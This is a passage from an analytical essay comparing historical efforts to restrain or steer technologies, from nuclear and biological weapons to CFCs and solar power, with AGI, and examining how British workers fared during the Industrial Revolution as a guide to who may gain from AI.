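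The main restraint on nuclear weapons was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Five states that had already tested weapons promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build a bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count it and use seals and cameras to detect diversion. Inspection is feasible because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make without large, specialised plants. At first the inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared, and they discovered how far Iraq's secret weapons programme had got only after the Gulf War of 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

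The treaty does not deserve all the credit. Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to avert, not making a forecast. Bombs were also expensive, and the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored weapons of their own. A determinist could reply that American protection was a close substitute for having a bomb. That is probably right, but it weakens the determinist's general claim, because governments created that substitute by negotiating alliances, which shows that whether a technology has a substitute can depend on policy.

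The restraint may not last. SIPRI reports that the treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February. SIPRI expects the world total, about 12,187 warheads in January, to start rising after decades of decline.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. He gave up little, since the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It provided no inspectors. A state that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused might have a veto.

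The Soviet Union, one of the three states entrusted with keeping the convention's text, signed it and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives the programme as his best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider wrong.

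Inspection is harder for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons because a factory can use the same fermenters to make vaccines and anthrax. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. Even so, no army is known to have used germ weapons on a large scale since the Second World War. The taboo probably helped, as did the fact that these weapons act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. Because their military advantage was so doubtful, the case is weak evidence of whether people can resist an overwhelming one, though it does show how badly a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance.

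### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment that could have put genes from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but postponed it when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

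About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more containment it needed, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines that were binding on every institution it funded but voluntary for private companies.

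Scientists followed the NIH rules mainly to protect their grants and reputations. In 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted that it had worked on the insulin gene with a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but they still had to explain themselves to a Senate committee. The NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria.

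The pause lasted about seven months. Barnett and colleagues allow for delay and regulation, so it doesn't refute their argument. But for a short time, researchers in a field with enormous commercial promise did put safeguards ahead of their most worrying experiments. Conditions were unusually favourable, since there were few laboratories, most of the leading researchers knew one another, and nobody had a product to sell. The organisers also made agreement easier by keeping biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Korzekwa thinks scientists have the most influence over a technology at this early stage. He doubts that a research taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already invested their careers.

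### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for replacements but cut back the search around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

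British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year DuPont said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by around 1998, and less than three years later they agreed to phase them out. Rich countries gave up these cheap, useful chemicals first and paid into a fund to help poorer countries follow. Members report how much of the chemicals they make and trade, and the protocol restricts trade in them with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

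Scientists can also check the result by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down and emissions fell.

Governments committed themselves to the Montreal Protocol before the main substitutes for CFCs were on the market, and the commitment gave companies a reason to finish developing them. The common explanation that the protocol succeeded because substitutes already existed is therefore partly wrong. CFCs were easier to restrict than AI in another respect, though. Countries were not in a race over them, because a country that gave them up did not become weaker than one that kept them.

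### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned it. The UN adopted a nonbinding declaration against it in 2005, and the United States still has no federal ban. Nobody inspects fertility clinics for clones, but doctors who tried it would face prison in some countries and professional ruin in most. No one has confirmed the birth of a human clone.

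They answer that a cloning programme would take decades or even centuries to give a country any real advantage, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This is fair, and parents who want children also have other ways of having them. Cloning was also very unreliable at first, and Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. Technical difficulty has been a weaker explanation since 2018, when Chinese researchers announced the birth of two cloned monkeys. Cloning is good evidence that revulsion can hold back a technology for thirty years when few people badly want it, but demand for AI is stronger.

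### British machinery and American encryption

In the cases that Barnett and colleagues prefer, governments tried to keep a valuable invention from spreading. Britain restricted the export of textile machinery from the 1770s and barred skilled workers from taking their knowledge abroad. Customs officers could search ships, but they had no way to find designs that workers had memorized. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the machines from memory. Another Englishman, William Cockerill, was making textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1799. Parliament dropped the ban on emigration in 1824 and most of the machinery controls in 1843. Industry in continental Europe lagged behind Britain's for decades, but war and more expensive coal may explain that better than the export laws do.

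American officials faced an even harder task with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. They classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Two years later the White House promoted the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, with spare keys held by the government. Few people wanted one, and in 1994 a researcher found a way around the spare-key system.

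Investigators dropped the case against Zimmermann in 1996 without charging him, though Barnett and colleagues write that the government prosecuted developers. The Clipper chip failed quickly, but the export rules dated from the Cold War and Washington did not lift most of them until 2000, so the whole effort did not collapse within five years, as Barnett and colleagues also claim. The rules had a bad effect, because American companies complied by shipping software with deliberately weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

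*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that such failures happen because preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread. Once it exists, people have the designs and can see the benefits. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a partial exception. By the 1960s, physicists in many countries understood how a bomb worked, but their governments still needed scarce material that inspectors could look for. Foreign programmers faced no comparable obstacle to getting a copy of PGP.

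### Solar power

Drago considers renewable energy one of the best examples in history of differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. Governments paid for renewable energy when it could not compete with coal, and it eventually became competitive.

Government support helped make solar panels cheap. In 1976 they cost more than $100 per watt of capacity in today's money, which was acceptable for satellites but too expensive for houses. Governments funded research after the 1973 oil crisis. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour of solar electricity for twenty years, several times the market price. Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production to meet the demand. Panels cost about 40 cents per watt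 by 2019, and by 2024 Chinese factories were selling them for roughly 10 cents.

The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. If x is that total, the cost follows C = C₁x⁻ᵇ, where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings therefore cut the cost by nearly 90%. On this account, early subsidies made later panels cheap by funding the production that gave manufacturers experience. The formula alone cannot prove this, because lower prices also lead people to buy more panels, and some of the savings came from advances elsewhere, such as in computer chips. Still, few private buyers would have paid the prices charged during the early doublings.

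Korzekwa describes nuclear power as the same process in reverse. The cost of a plant fell with experience until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Limits on the use of a technology can therefore slow its development. He is unsure whether this would hold for dangerous AI, because a company might be able to improve such a system internally without selling it.

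Renewables supplied 32% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the energy think tank Ember. Their share has been growing by only a point or two a year, so Drago is wrong that they now supply "close to half of total electricity production". He may have been thinking of capacity, since the International Renewable Energy Agency calculated that renewables made up about 46% of the world's installed generating capacity at the end of 2024. Solar and wind farms produce less electricity per unit of capacity than most other plants because they depend on the weather. Nearly half of the renewable electricity came from hydropower, which spread long before anyone subsidised it for climate reasons. Solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity.

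Drago's main point still holds after the correction, since governments did make a weak technology competitive. But it took about forty years, and fossil fuel use was still at a record high in 2024. Speeding up a better alternative does not by itself remove what it was meant to replace. Solar power was also an easy substitute, because electricity is the same whatever produces it.

Drago wants investors and engineers to do something similar with AI that helps people work rather than replacing them. He thinks they need to do it soon, while most people still earn wages and can pay for such tools. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, likewise argues that the US government should speed up defensive AI capabilities, because the order in which capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive. It cites nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA as technologies whose course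 the government has already changed. These examples show that the government can speed up a technology, but not that it can hold back a more profitable rival in the meantime.

### Collections of restraint

The cases so far are famous, which may make them misleading. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has gathered about 160 candidate examples of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) points out that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable. The examples include radioactive dust as a weapon, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet precursor of the internet, and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the thirty-odd countries that built or considered nuclear weapons also gave up the idea.

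AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has a shorter list and a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers have studied three cases in detail.

- Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has blocked most experiments.
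- Some countries have rejected nuclear power or regulated it heavily, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives.
- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but none took place until several vaccines already had approval.

Korzekwa, who draws lessons from the three cases, thinks social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially where regulation backed them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might not have survived the scandal. He also notes that regulators are blamed when they approve something harmful but seldom when they block something useful, so they lean towards caution. A single respected scientist can sometimes lift a taboo. After Paul Crutzen published a paper in 2006 on reflecting sunlight,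 the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

His biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted by the trillion dollars. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but their makers might not have earned any more, since demand was not going to disappear in a month. In that case, they had no financial temptation to resist. AI developers, by contrast, expect to collect a good deal of what their systems are worth, and investors have backed that expectation with very large sums.

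Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because both leave out the attempts that failed. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature for examples of restraint, and Maas also set out to find technologies that people had not pursued. Barnett and colleagues mostly list controls that failed, apart from those on cloning and nuclear power, so their list has the opposite problem. A fair estimate would start with every technology that somebody seriously tried to stop, and no one has compiled such a list.

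The reasons for restraint are also hard to establish. Maas suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. He says that many of his cases need much more study. Restraint may nevertheless be more common than it looks, because people forget weapons that were planned but never built. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and several classes of weapon as plausible cases that its researchers have not yet investigated.

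### Comparing the cases with AGI

Four features seem to explain much of the difference between the cases: how much an adopter gains, whether a substitute exists, how easily others can detect cheating, and how many parties have to cooperate. The ratings below are rough, and anyone rating the cases now knows how they turned out, which makes the pattern look clearer than it would have at the time.

| Case | Advantage | Close substitutes | Verifiability | Actors who had to cooperate | Result |
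|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Very high | None | Low without intrusive inspection | Two that mattered | No agreement; arms race |
| Nuclear weapons since 1968 | Very high | Partial, through an ally's protection | Fairly high | Nearly all states | Nine nuclear states; Kennedy feared up to 25 |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Yes, other weapons | Very low | Nearly all states | Ban, with massive secret cheating |
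| Recombinant DNA | High but slow | Few | Moderate | A small field with few funders | Short pause, then safety rules |
| CFCs | Modest | Yes, once regulation encouraged them | High | A few large producers, then all states | Almost complete phase-out |
| Human cloning | Slow and uncertain | Yes, for most parents | Moderate | Many clinics and states | No confirmed birth |
| British machinery | High | Poor | Low | Any skilled worker or smuggler | Spread within decades |
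| Encryption | High | Poor | Very low | Anyone with a computer | Controls abandoned |
| Solar power (redirection) | Low at first | Yes, fossil fuels | Not needed | A few governments willing to pay | Cheap, but still a small share |

Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty combines a very high advantage with substantial restraint. The determinists' claim therefore holds in a narrower form. No case here shows the world deciding to go without a technology that was quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable, but the treaty years suggest that governments can limit such a technology to a few countries for decades. People disagree about where AGI belongs in the table.

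Barnett and colleagues would rate AI's advantage higher than that of any technology above, since they expect it to raise productivity in nearly every kind of work. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI could be harder to limit than the bomb because they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, whereas a country that can certainly strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. But a system that its owners cannot control is a doubtful advantage to them. If leaders came to believe that AGI would be uncontrollable, they might see it more as their predecessors saw germ weapons. They would have to be persuaded, though, before anything had gone badly wrong, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the accident risks of AI are harder to see than those of a weapon that had just destroyed two cities.

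The Mechanize founders argue that tools for workers cannot substitute for AI that replaces them, just as a better vacuum cleaner cannot compete with a thousand robots cleaning a thousand rooms. Drago replies that AI systems still have weaknesses, and that people with well-designed tools could stay competitive for a long time. The history of CFCs and solar power partly supports him, because the alternatives looked inadequate until governments created demand for them. But a new coolant only had to match the old one, while tools for human workers would have to keep up with AI agents as they improve.

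Limits on AI may be easier to verify while a model is being trained than after it is released. Korzekwa notes that a half-built nuclear reactor is easy to recognise, but outsiders may struggle to tell a data centre training a powerful AI from one updating a search engine. He expects the lessons of nuclear power to carry over better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that others can track. Training the most capable models currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which makes it somewhat like enriching uranium. But a finished model is a file, and once somebody publishes or steals it, controlling it is much more like controlling PGP. Any limit would therefore have to take effect before then.

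The number of actors also supports both readings. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that private companies lead in AI, that the knowledge is international, and that entering the field is easier than building a bomb was in the 1940s. People who favour restraint can answer that only a handful of companies train frontier models, far fewer than the number of states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 1946 agreement between just two governments would have been enough, and they failed to reach it. Korzekwa warns that the world could repeat its success with nuclear technology and still fail with AI, because two nuclear power stations are only roughly twice as risky as one, while a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

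## What decided who gained from earlier technological change?

Britain failed to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad, and nobody stopped its use at home for long. But the spread of the machinery did not determine who would gain from it. British workers waited decades for a clear share of what the Industrial Revolution produced, and then their grandchildren did much better. If politics caused that improvement, people may be able to decide who gains from AI even if they cannot decide whether it arrives. But people may have less influence over who gains than reformers hope if markets would have brought the improvement anyway.

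### Output and wages, 1780 to 1840

In 1845, Friedrich Engels published an account of English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named this period and measured how far wages lagged behind output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

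These figures imply a change in labour's share, the part of national income that goes to workers, which equals the average wage divided by output per worker. From 1780 to 1840 wages grew by a factor of 1.12 and output per worker by a factor of 1.46. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.77, so labour's share would have been about 23% smaller in 1840 than in 1780. The same calculation for 1840 to 1900 gives a rise of about 17%. Allen's own estimates show smaller changes, with labour's share falling from about 60% of national income in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovering by 1900. As labour's share fell, capital's share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%.

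In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Nicholas Crafts (2020) disputes these numbers, some of which rest on his own earlier work. He calculates that Allen's method should give 39% for output per worker, and newer data give about 38%. The 12% comes from a wage index by Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own adjustment of that index rises by 18%. Other historians find larger gains. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that real wages rose by 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series, and Allen points out that even in Clark's series, wages stop rising for part of the period.

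Crafts's more basic objection concerns prices. Comparing wages with the price of what workers bought, mostly food and rent, shows how well they lived, but calculating labour's share requires comparing wages with the price of what Britain produced. The two comparisons give different answers because cotton cloth and other exports were quickly getting cheaper. Measured against the prices of British output, wages rose by about 44% between 1780 and 1840, slightly more than output per worker did.

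| Estimate for 1780–1840 | Output per worker | Real wage | Wage relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's headline figures | +46% | +12% | −23% |
| Crafts's correction of Allen | +39% | +18% | −15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf's wages | +38% | +35% | −2% |
| Clark's wages | +38% | +46.5% | +6% |
| Crafts, using prices of British output | +38% | +44% | +4% |

Crafts therefore thinks the 23% fall never happened. On his figures, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners. He concludes that this period is not a precedent for machines destroying labour's share. His argument about prices is convincing, and writers on AI should stop treating the 23% as an established fact. But workers needed food as well as cloth, and even on Crafts's figures, what they could buy with their pay rose by only 27% between 1770 and 1840, while output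 per worker rose by 44%. Some of the difference went to customers abroad, who got much of the benefit of cheaper cloth as the price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40% between 1801 and 1840.

### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to particular trades. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson follow cotton workers through two waves of machinery. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Spinners rioted against the machines in 1779 but soon stopped, because cheap yarn created a great deal of work for weavers, who wove it into cloth on handlooms at home. Weaving was easy to learn, and many former spinners took it up. In the good years before 1800, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day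 week.

Those years did not last. Average weekly pay for a handloom weaver fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's earnings would have bought. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds in the early 1820s. By the 1830s weavers were said to work fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week.

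Acemoglu and Johnson connect this collapse with the power loom, which let factories weave by machine, but the dates fit only partly. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, and the first power looms had hardly been faster than hand weaving, so there were too few machines to explain most of the fall in pay by then. War had disrupted trade, and the number of weavers rose by about 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as their wages fell. The power loom did replace most handloom weavers later, and by 1850 only 43,000 remained.

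Most weavers stayed because they had nowhere else to go. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to take in the rest. One historian thought weavers stayed because they valued independence over better factory pay, and perhaps some did.

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though nobody has found direct proof. They call his earlier belief the "productivity bandwagon", the idea that higher productivity automatically raises wages.

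### Whose side Parliament took

In 1808 the weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected a bill to set one. In 1835 a committee that had heard their evidence supported creating local boards to set their pay, but the Commons rejected that too. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten men could vote, and until 1824 the law forbade workers to join together to demand higher wages.

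A legal minimum rate of pay might not have saved the weavers. It could have discouraged newcomers from joining an overcrowded trade, but it would also have given employers a reason to buy power looms sooner. Compensating the weavers would have avoided that problem. Parliament knew how to compensate people for losses caused by a change in the law. In 1833 it voted £20 million to slave owners when it abolished slavery in most of the empire.

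The Luddites were mostly workers in other trades. Their campaign began in 1811 among stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, who sent threatening letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The knitters earned their living with the knitting frame, a machine invented in 1589. They broke the frames of employers who made shoddy stockings, cut pay or hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears, did face machines that could replace them. Parliament had repealed old laws in 1809 that the croppers had hoped to use against those machines. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms.

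Most Luddites were skilled users of machines who were fighting over pay and the terms on which employers brought machines in, so "Luddite" is a poor name for someone who dislikes new technology. The state ended the dispute by force. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

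Machine-breaking occasionally worked for a time. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the "Captain Swing" riots of the early 1830s because the machines took away their winter work, and some farmers went back to threshing by hand for years.

### Why wages rose afterwards

By Allen's figures, real wages did not grow between 1800 and 1830. They grew by 0.86% a year over the next thirty years and by 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900. Many of the century's reforms came too late to have started this rise.

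The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rules. An act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. These laws made work less brutal, but they did not set wages. Historians disagree about how much the laws reduced child labour. Clark Nardinelli argued that mills were already employing fewer children as machines improved and families became less poor, so the law mainly sped up a change that had already begun.

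Unions became lawful in 1824 but remained weak. Until 1875 an employer could have a worker prosecuted, and even jailed, for leaving before a contract ended. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that after Parliament abolished these prosecutions, wages rose in the counties that had used them most. This is good evidence that workers' legal position affected their pay. However, wages had already been rising for half a century by 1900, when unions had only about two million members, roughly one worker in eight.

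Most working men gained the vote later still, through acts in 1867 and 1884, as the Reform Act of 1832 had mainly enfranchised the middle class. Parliament created a national system of elementary schools in 1870 and made attendance compulsory in 1880, too late to affect wages in the 1850s. Wider suffrage probably mattered more for later government spending on workers, such as old-age pensions from 1909, than for the first rise in pay.

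The growth of new kinds of work fits the dates better. Railways needed drivers, engineers and clerks from the 1830s. Crafts reports that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. This growth did little to help a fifty-year-old weaver, but it gave his children other kinds of work to go into.

Allen thinks the main cause was investment. New inventions made workers more productive only if they had more equipment, and growing towns also needed houses and roads. Firms could not easily replace workers with machines. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily they could, at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. If wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2% more capital per worker. Capital was therefore scarce after 1800, and its owners earned high profits. They saved part of those profits, whereas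 workers on average saved nothing, so investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to go with the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with productivity.

On this account, the same process caused both the delay and the recovery, and nobody had to choose either. Allen regards the Napoleonic Wars, cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate as secondary. His model reproduces the timing of the change even though he set its main parameters using income shares from only 1770 and 1860. But the model leaves out unions and votes, so it cannot measure what they contributed. It also assumes that only property owners save. A government that taxed them and built houses and sewers could have supplied some of the missing capital.

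Population growth may explain as much of the delay in wage growth as technology does. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the delay disappeared. *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870, also attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. But this cannot be the whole explanation either, because Britain's population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly.

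### *Power and Progress*

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson give politics a larger role. They argue that technology benefits most people only when it creates a need for workers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. A City Journal review quotes their view that technological change "is never enough by itself to raise wages".

Acemoglu developed the economics behind this with Pascual Restrepo. They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. In the simplest version, the average wage is w = s × (Y/L), where Y/L is output per worker and s is labour's share, which equals the fraction of tasks that people do. Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks and people do 60. If machines take over six of them, s falls from 0.60 to 0.54. On its own, this displacement effect would cut wages by 10%. The machines also raise output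 per worker, which is the productivity effect, but wages rise only if that gain exceeds about 11%. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces adds little output, so it tends to reduce wages.

The third effect comes from new tasks, such as driving trains. If people take on enough of these to bring s back to 0.60, their wages rise as fast as output. Acemoglu and Johnson say new tasks were not central to British industry until the railways, or widespread until after about 1850. They add that employers may pay workers less than the formula predicts if workers cannot bargain or vote.

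*Book review*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, objects that Acemoglu and Johnson seem to decide which technologies created tasks after seeing what happened to wages. They credit the telegraph with creating work, though it also replaced messengers, and they blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to steer innovation, because a government would have to sort helpful technologies from harmful ones in advance.

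Noahpinion also points out that China and Bangladesh industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines, and that their wages rose quickly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the work in both countries was sewing clothes, which still needs a person at each machine, and their factories could sell to countries that were already rich. Still, it shows that the kind of machine a country uses does not determine whether its wages rise.

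Other critics think Acemoglu and Johnson overrate the power of elites. Seabright (2024) notes that peasants' wages rose after the Black Death although their lords wanted to hold them down, and fell again more than a century later because the population had grown. He worries that people who blame every bad outcome on powerful groups will choose the wrong remedy. By contrast, in a sympathetic review, the Washington think tank CEPR complains that Acemoglu and Johnson do not take their argument far enough, because the well-off also depend on political power to secure their gains. In the cotton industry, for example, Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machinery and became enormously rich, while Samuel Crompton did not patent his spinning mule and died poor.

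The British evidence supports their theory's claim about displacement better than its claim about power. Machines clearly could ruin one group of workers while making the country richer. It is much less clear that wages in general would have stayed flat after 1840 without stronger unions or more voters, because wages rose before many workers belonged to unions or could vote. But political power did affect how long people worked, whether employers could have them jailed, and whether anyone compensated those who lost their trade.

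### Directing AI towards helping workers

A brief from the MIT Stone Center (2026) retells the story of Ricardo and the weavers for readers worried about AI. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson help to direct, draws the lesson that workers are more likely to gain if AI gives them new tasks than if companies use it mainly to replace them. For example, an AI system might let a nurse make diagnoses that only a doctor could make before. The Initiative adds that workers will need bargaining power even if AI gives them new tasks.

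In 2023 Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor proposed public funding for research on such tools. They also wanted to tax labour and equipment more equally, because American employers pay payroll tax on a worker but can often deduct the full cost of a machine at once. In 2025 Knowable Magazine reported that Acemoglu and Johnson were still calling for government intervention and retraining programmes.

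Senator Bernie Sanders would focus on sharing the gains. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes a video from October 2025 in which he proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy to fund health care for all. These measures would not require officials to predict which inventions help workers, but they would work best while most people still had jobs whose hours could be shortened.

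Policies that direct innovation depend on distinguishing tools that help workers from tools that replace them, which is hard to do. Acemoglu and Johnson open their 2024 paper with a historian's remark that the jenny, an early spinning machine, multiplied human hands, while the water-frame replaced human skill. But a tool that doubles what each worker can do also halves the number of workers needed, unless customers buy more. Spinners avoided this problem because demand for cotton grew enormously. A tool that helps accountants work twice as fast will help most of them only if clients want far more accounting.

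### The cleaning robots

Barnett and colleagues think tools that help workers will lose out anyway to machines that replace them. They compare a vacuum cleaner with a thousand robots that clean. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a factory can keep making robots. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

The argument is strong if the robots are cheap and as good as people, but cleaners would not necessarily disappear immediately. Suppose a robot cleans ten rooms a day and costs $50 a day to own and run. A cleaner who also does ten rooms can still find work only if she and her equipment cost no more than $50 a day. If better equipment lets her do twenty, the limit rises to $100. If the cost of robots then halves, her limit falls back to $50, and she would have to clean forty rooms a day to bring it back to $100. Handloom weavers were in a similar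 position after 1820, and hundreds of thousands of them kept working for less and less pay. Assisted workers can therefore remain employable while their pay falls. To prevent that, their tools have to improve about as fast as the machines that could replace them, unless customers will pay extra for a person.

Drago believes they can keep up for a long time. His company, Workshop Labs, is building AI models for individual users, so he has a commercial interest in this answer, much as Mechanize has in the opposite one. He expects threatened workers to create a "countermarket" by paying for whatever keeps them competitive. Individual workers far outnumber companies buying automation and change products faster, so the makers of assisting tools could learn and improve more quickly. He also thinks talented researchers can still choose what to build, since Meta reportedly had to offer one of them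 about $1.5 billion.

Drago describes three kinds of product. A personal model could learn what its user has learned from experience and work only for that user. Cheaper models that run on people's own computers would spread ownership more widely. Specialised systems could outperform general ones in fields such as biology without being able to take over whole jobs.

Drago admits that he cannot guarantee his plan will succeed. For it to work, workers must be able to keep control of models trained on their own skills, because an employer who obtained such a model could use it to replace them. The tools must also become good before too many customers lose their wages, and automation must remain unreliable for a while. When he wrote, he could cite a prominent researcher who called AI agents "slop", but that evidence is already out of date. Researchers will also lose some of their leverage as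 AI systems take over more AI research.

Barnett and colleagues need stronger assumptions than their cleaning example suggests. Machines would have to do every task at a lower cost than people, including tasks not yet invented, and customers would have to accept this and laws allow it. A patient may want a human nurse, and the law may require a human judge. If enough such work remained, wages could rise even after most present jobs had gone, because a richer society would spend more on work done by people.

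If those assumptions hold, the recovery that Allen describes would not happen again. In nineteenth-century Britain, profits paid for new capital, and new capital needed workers, so competition for workers eventually raised wages. AI systems that can replace workers completely are themselves capital, so investors could respond to higher wages by building more of them, and people would gain no bargaining power from the investment. Ricardo saw this possibility in an 1821 letter, where he wrote that if machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

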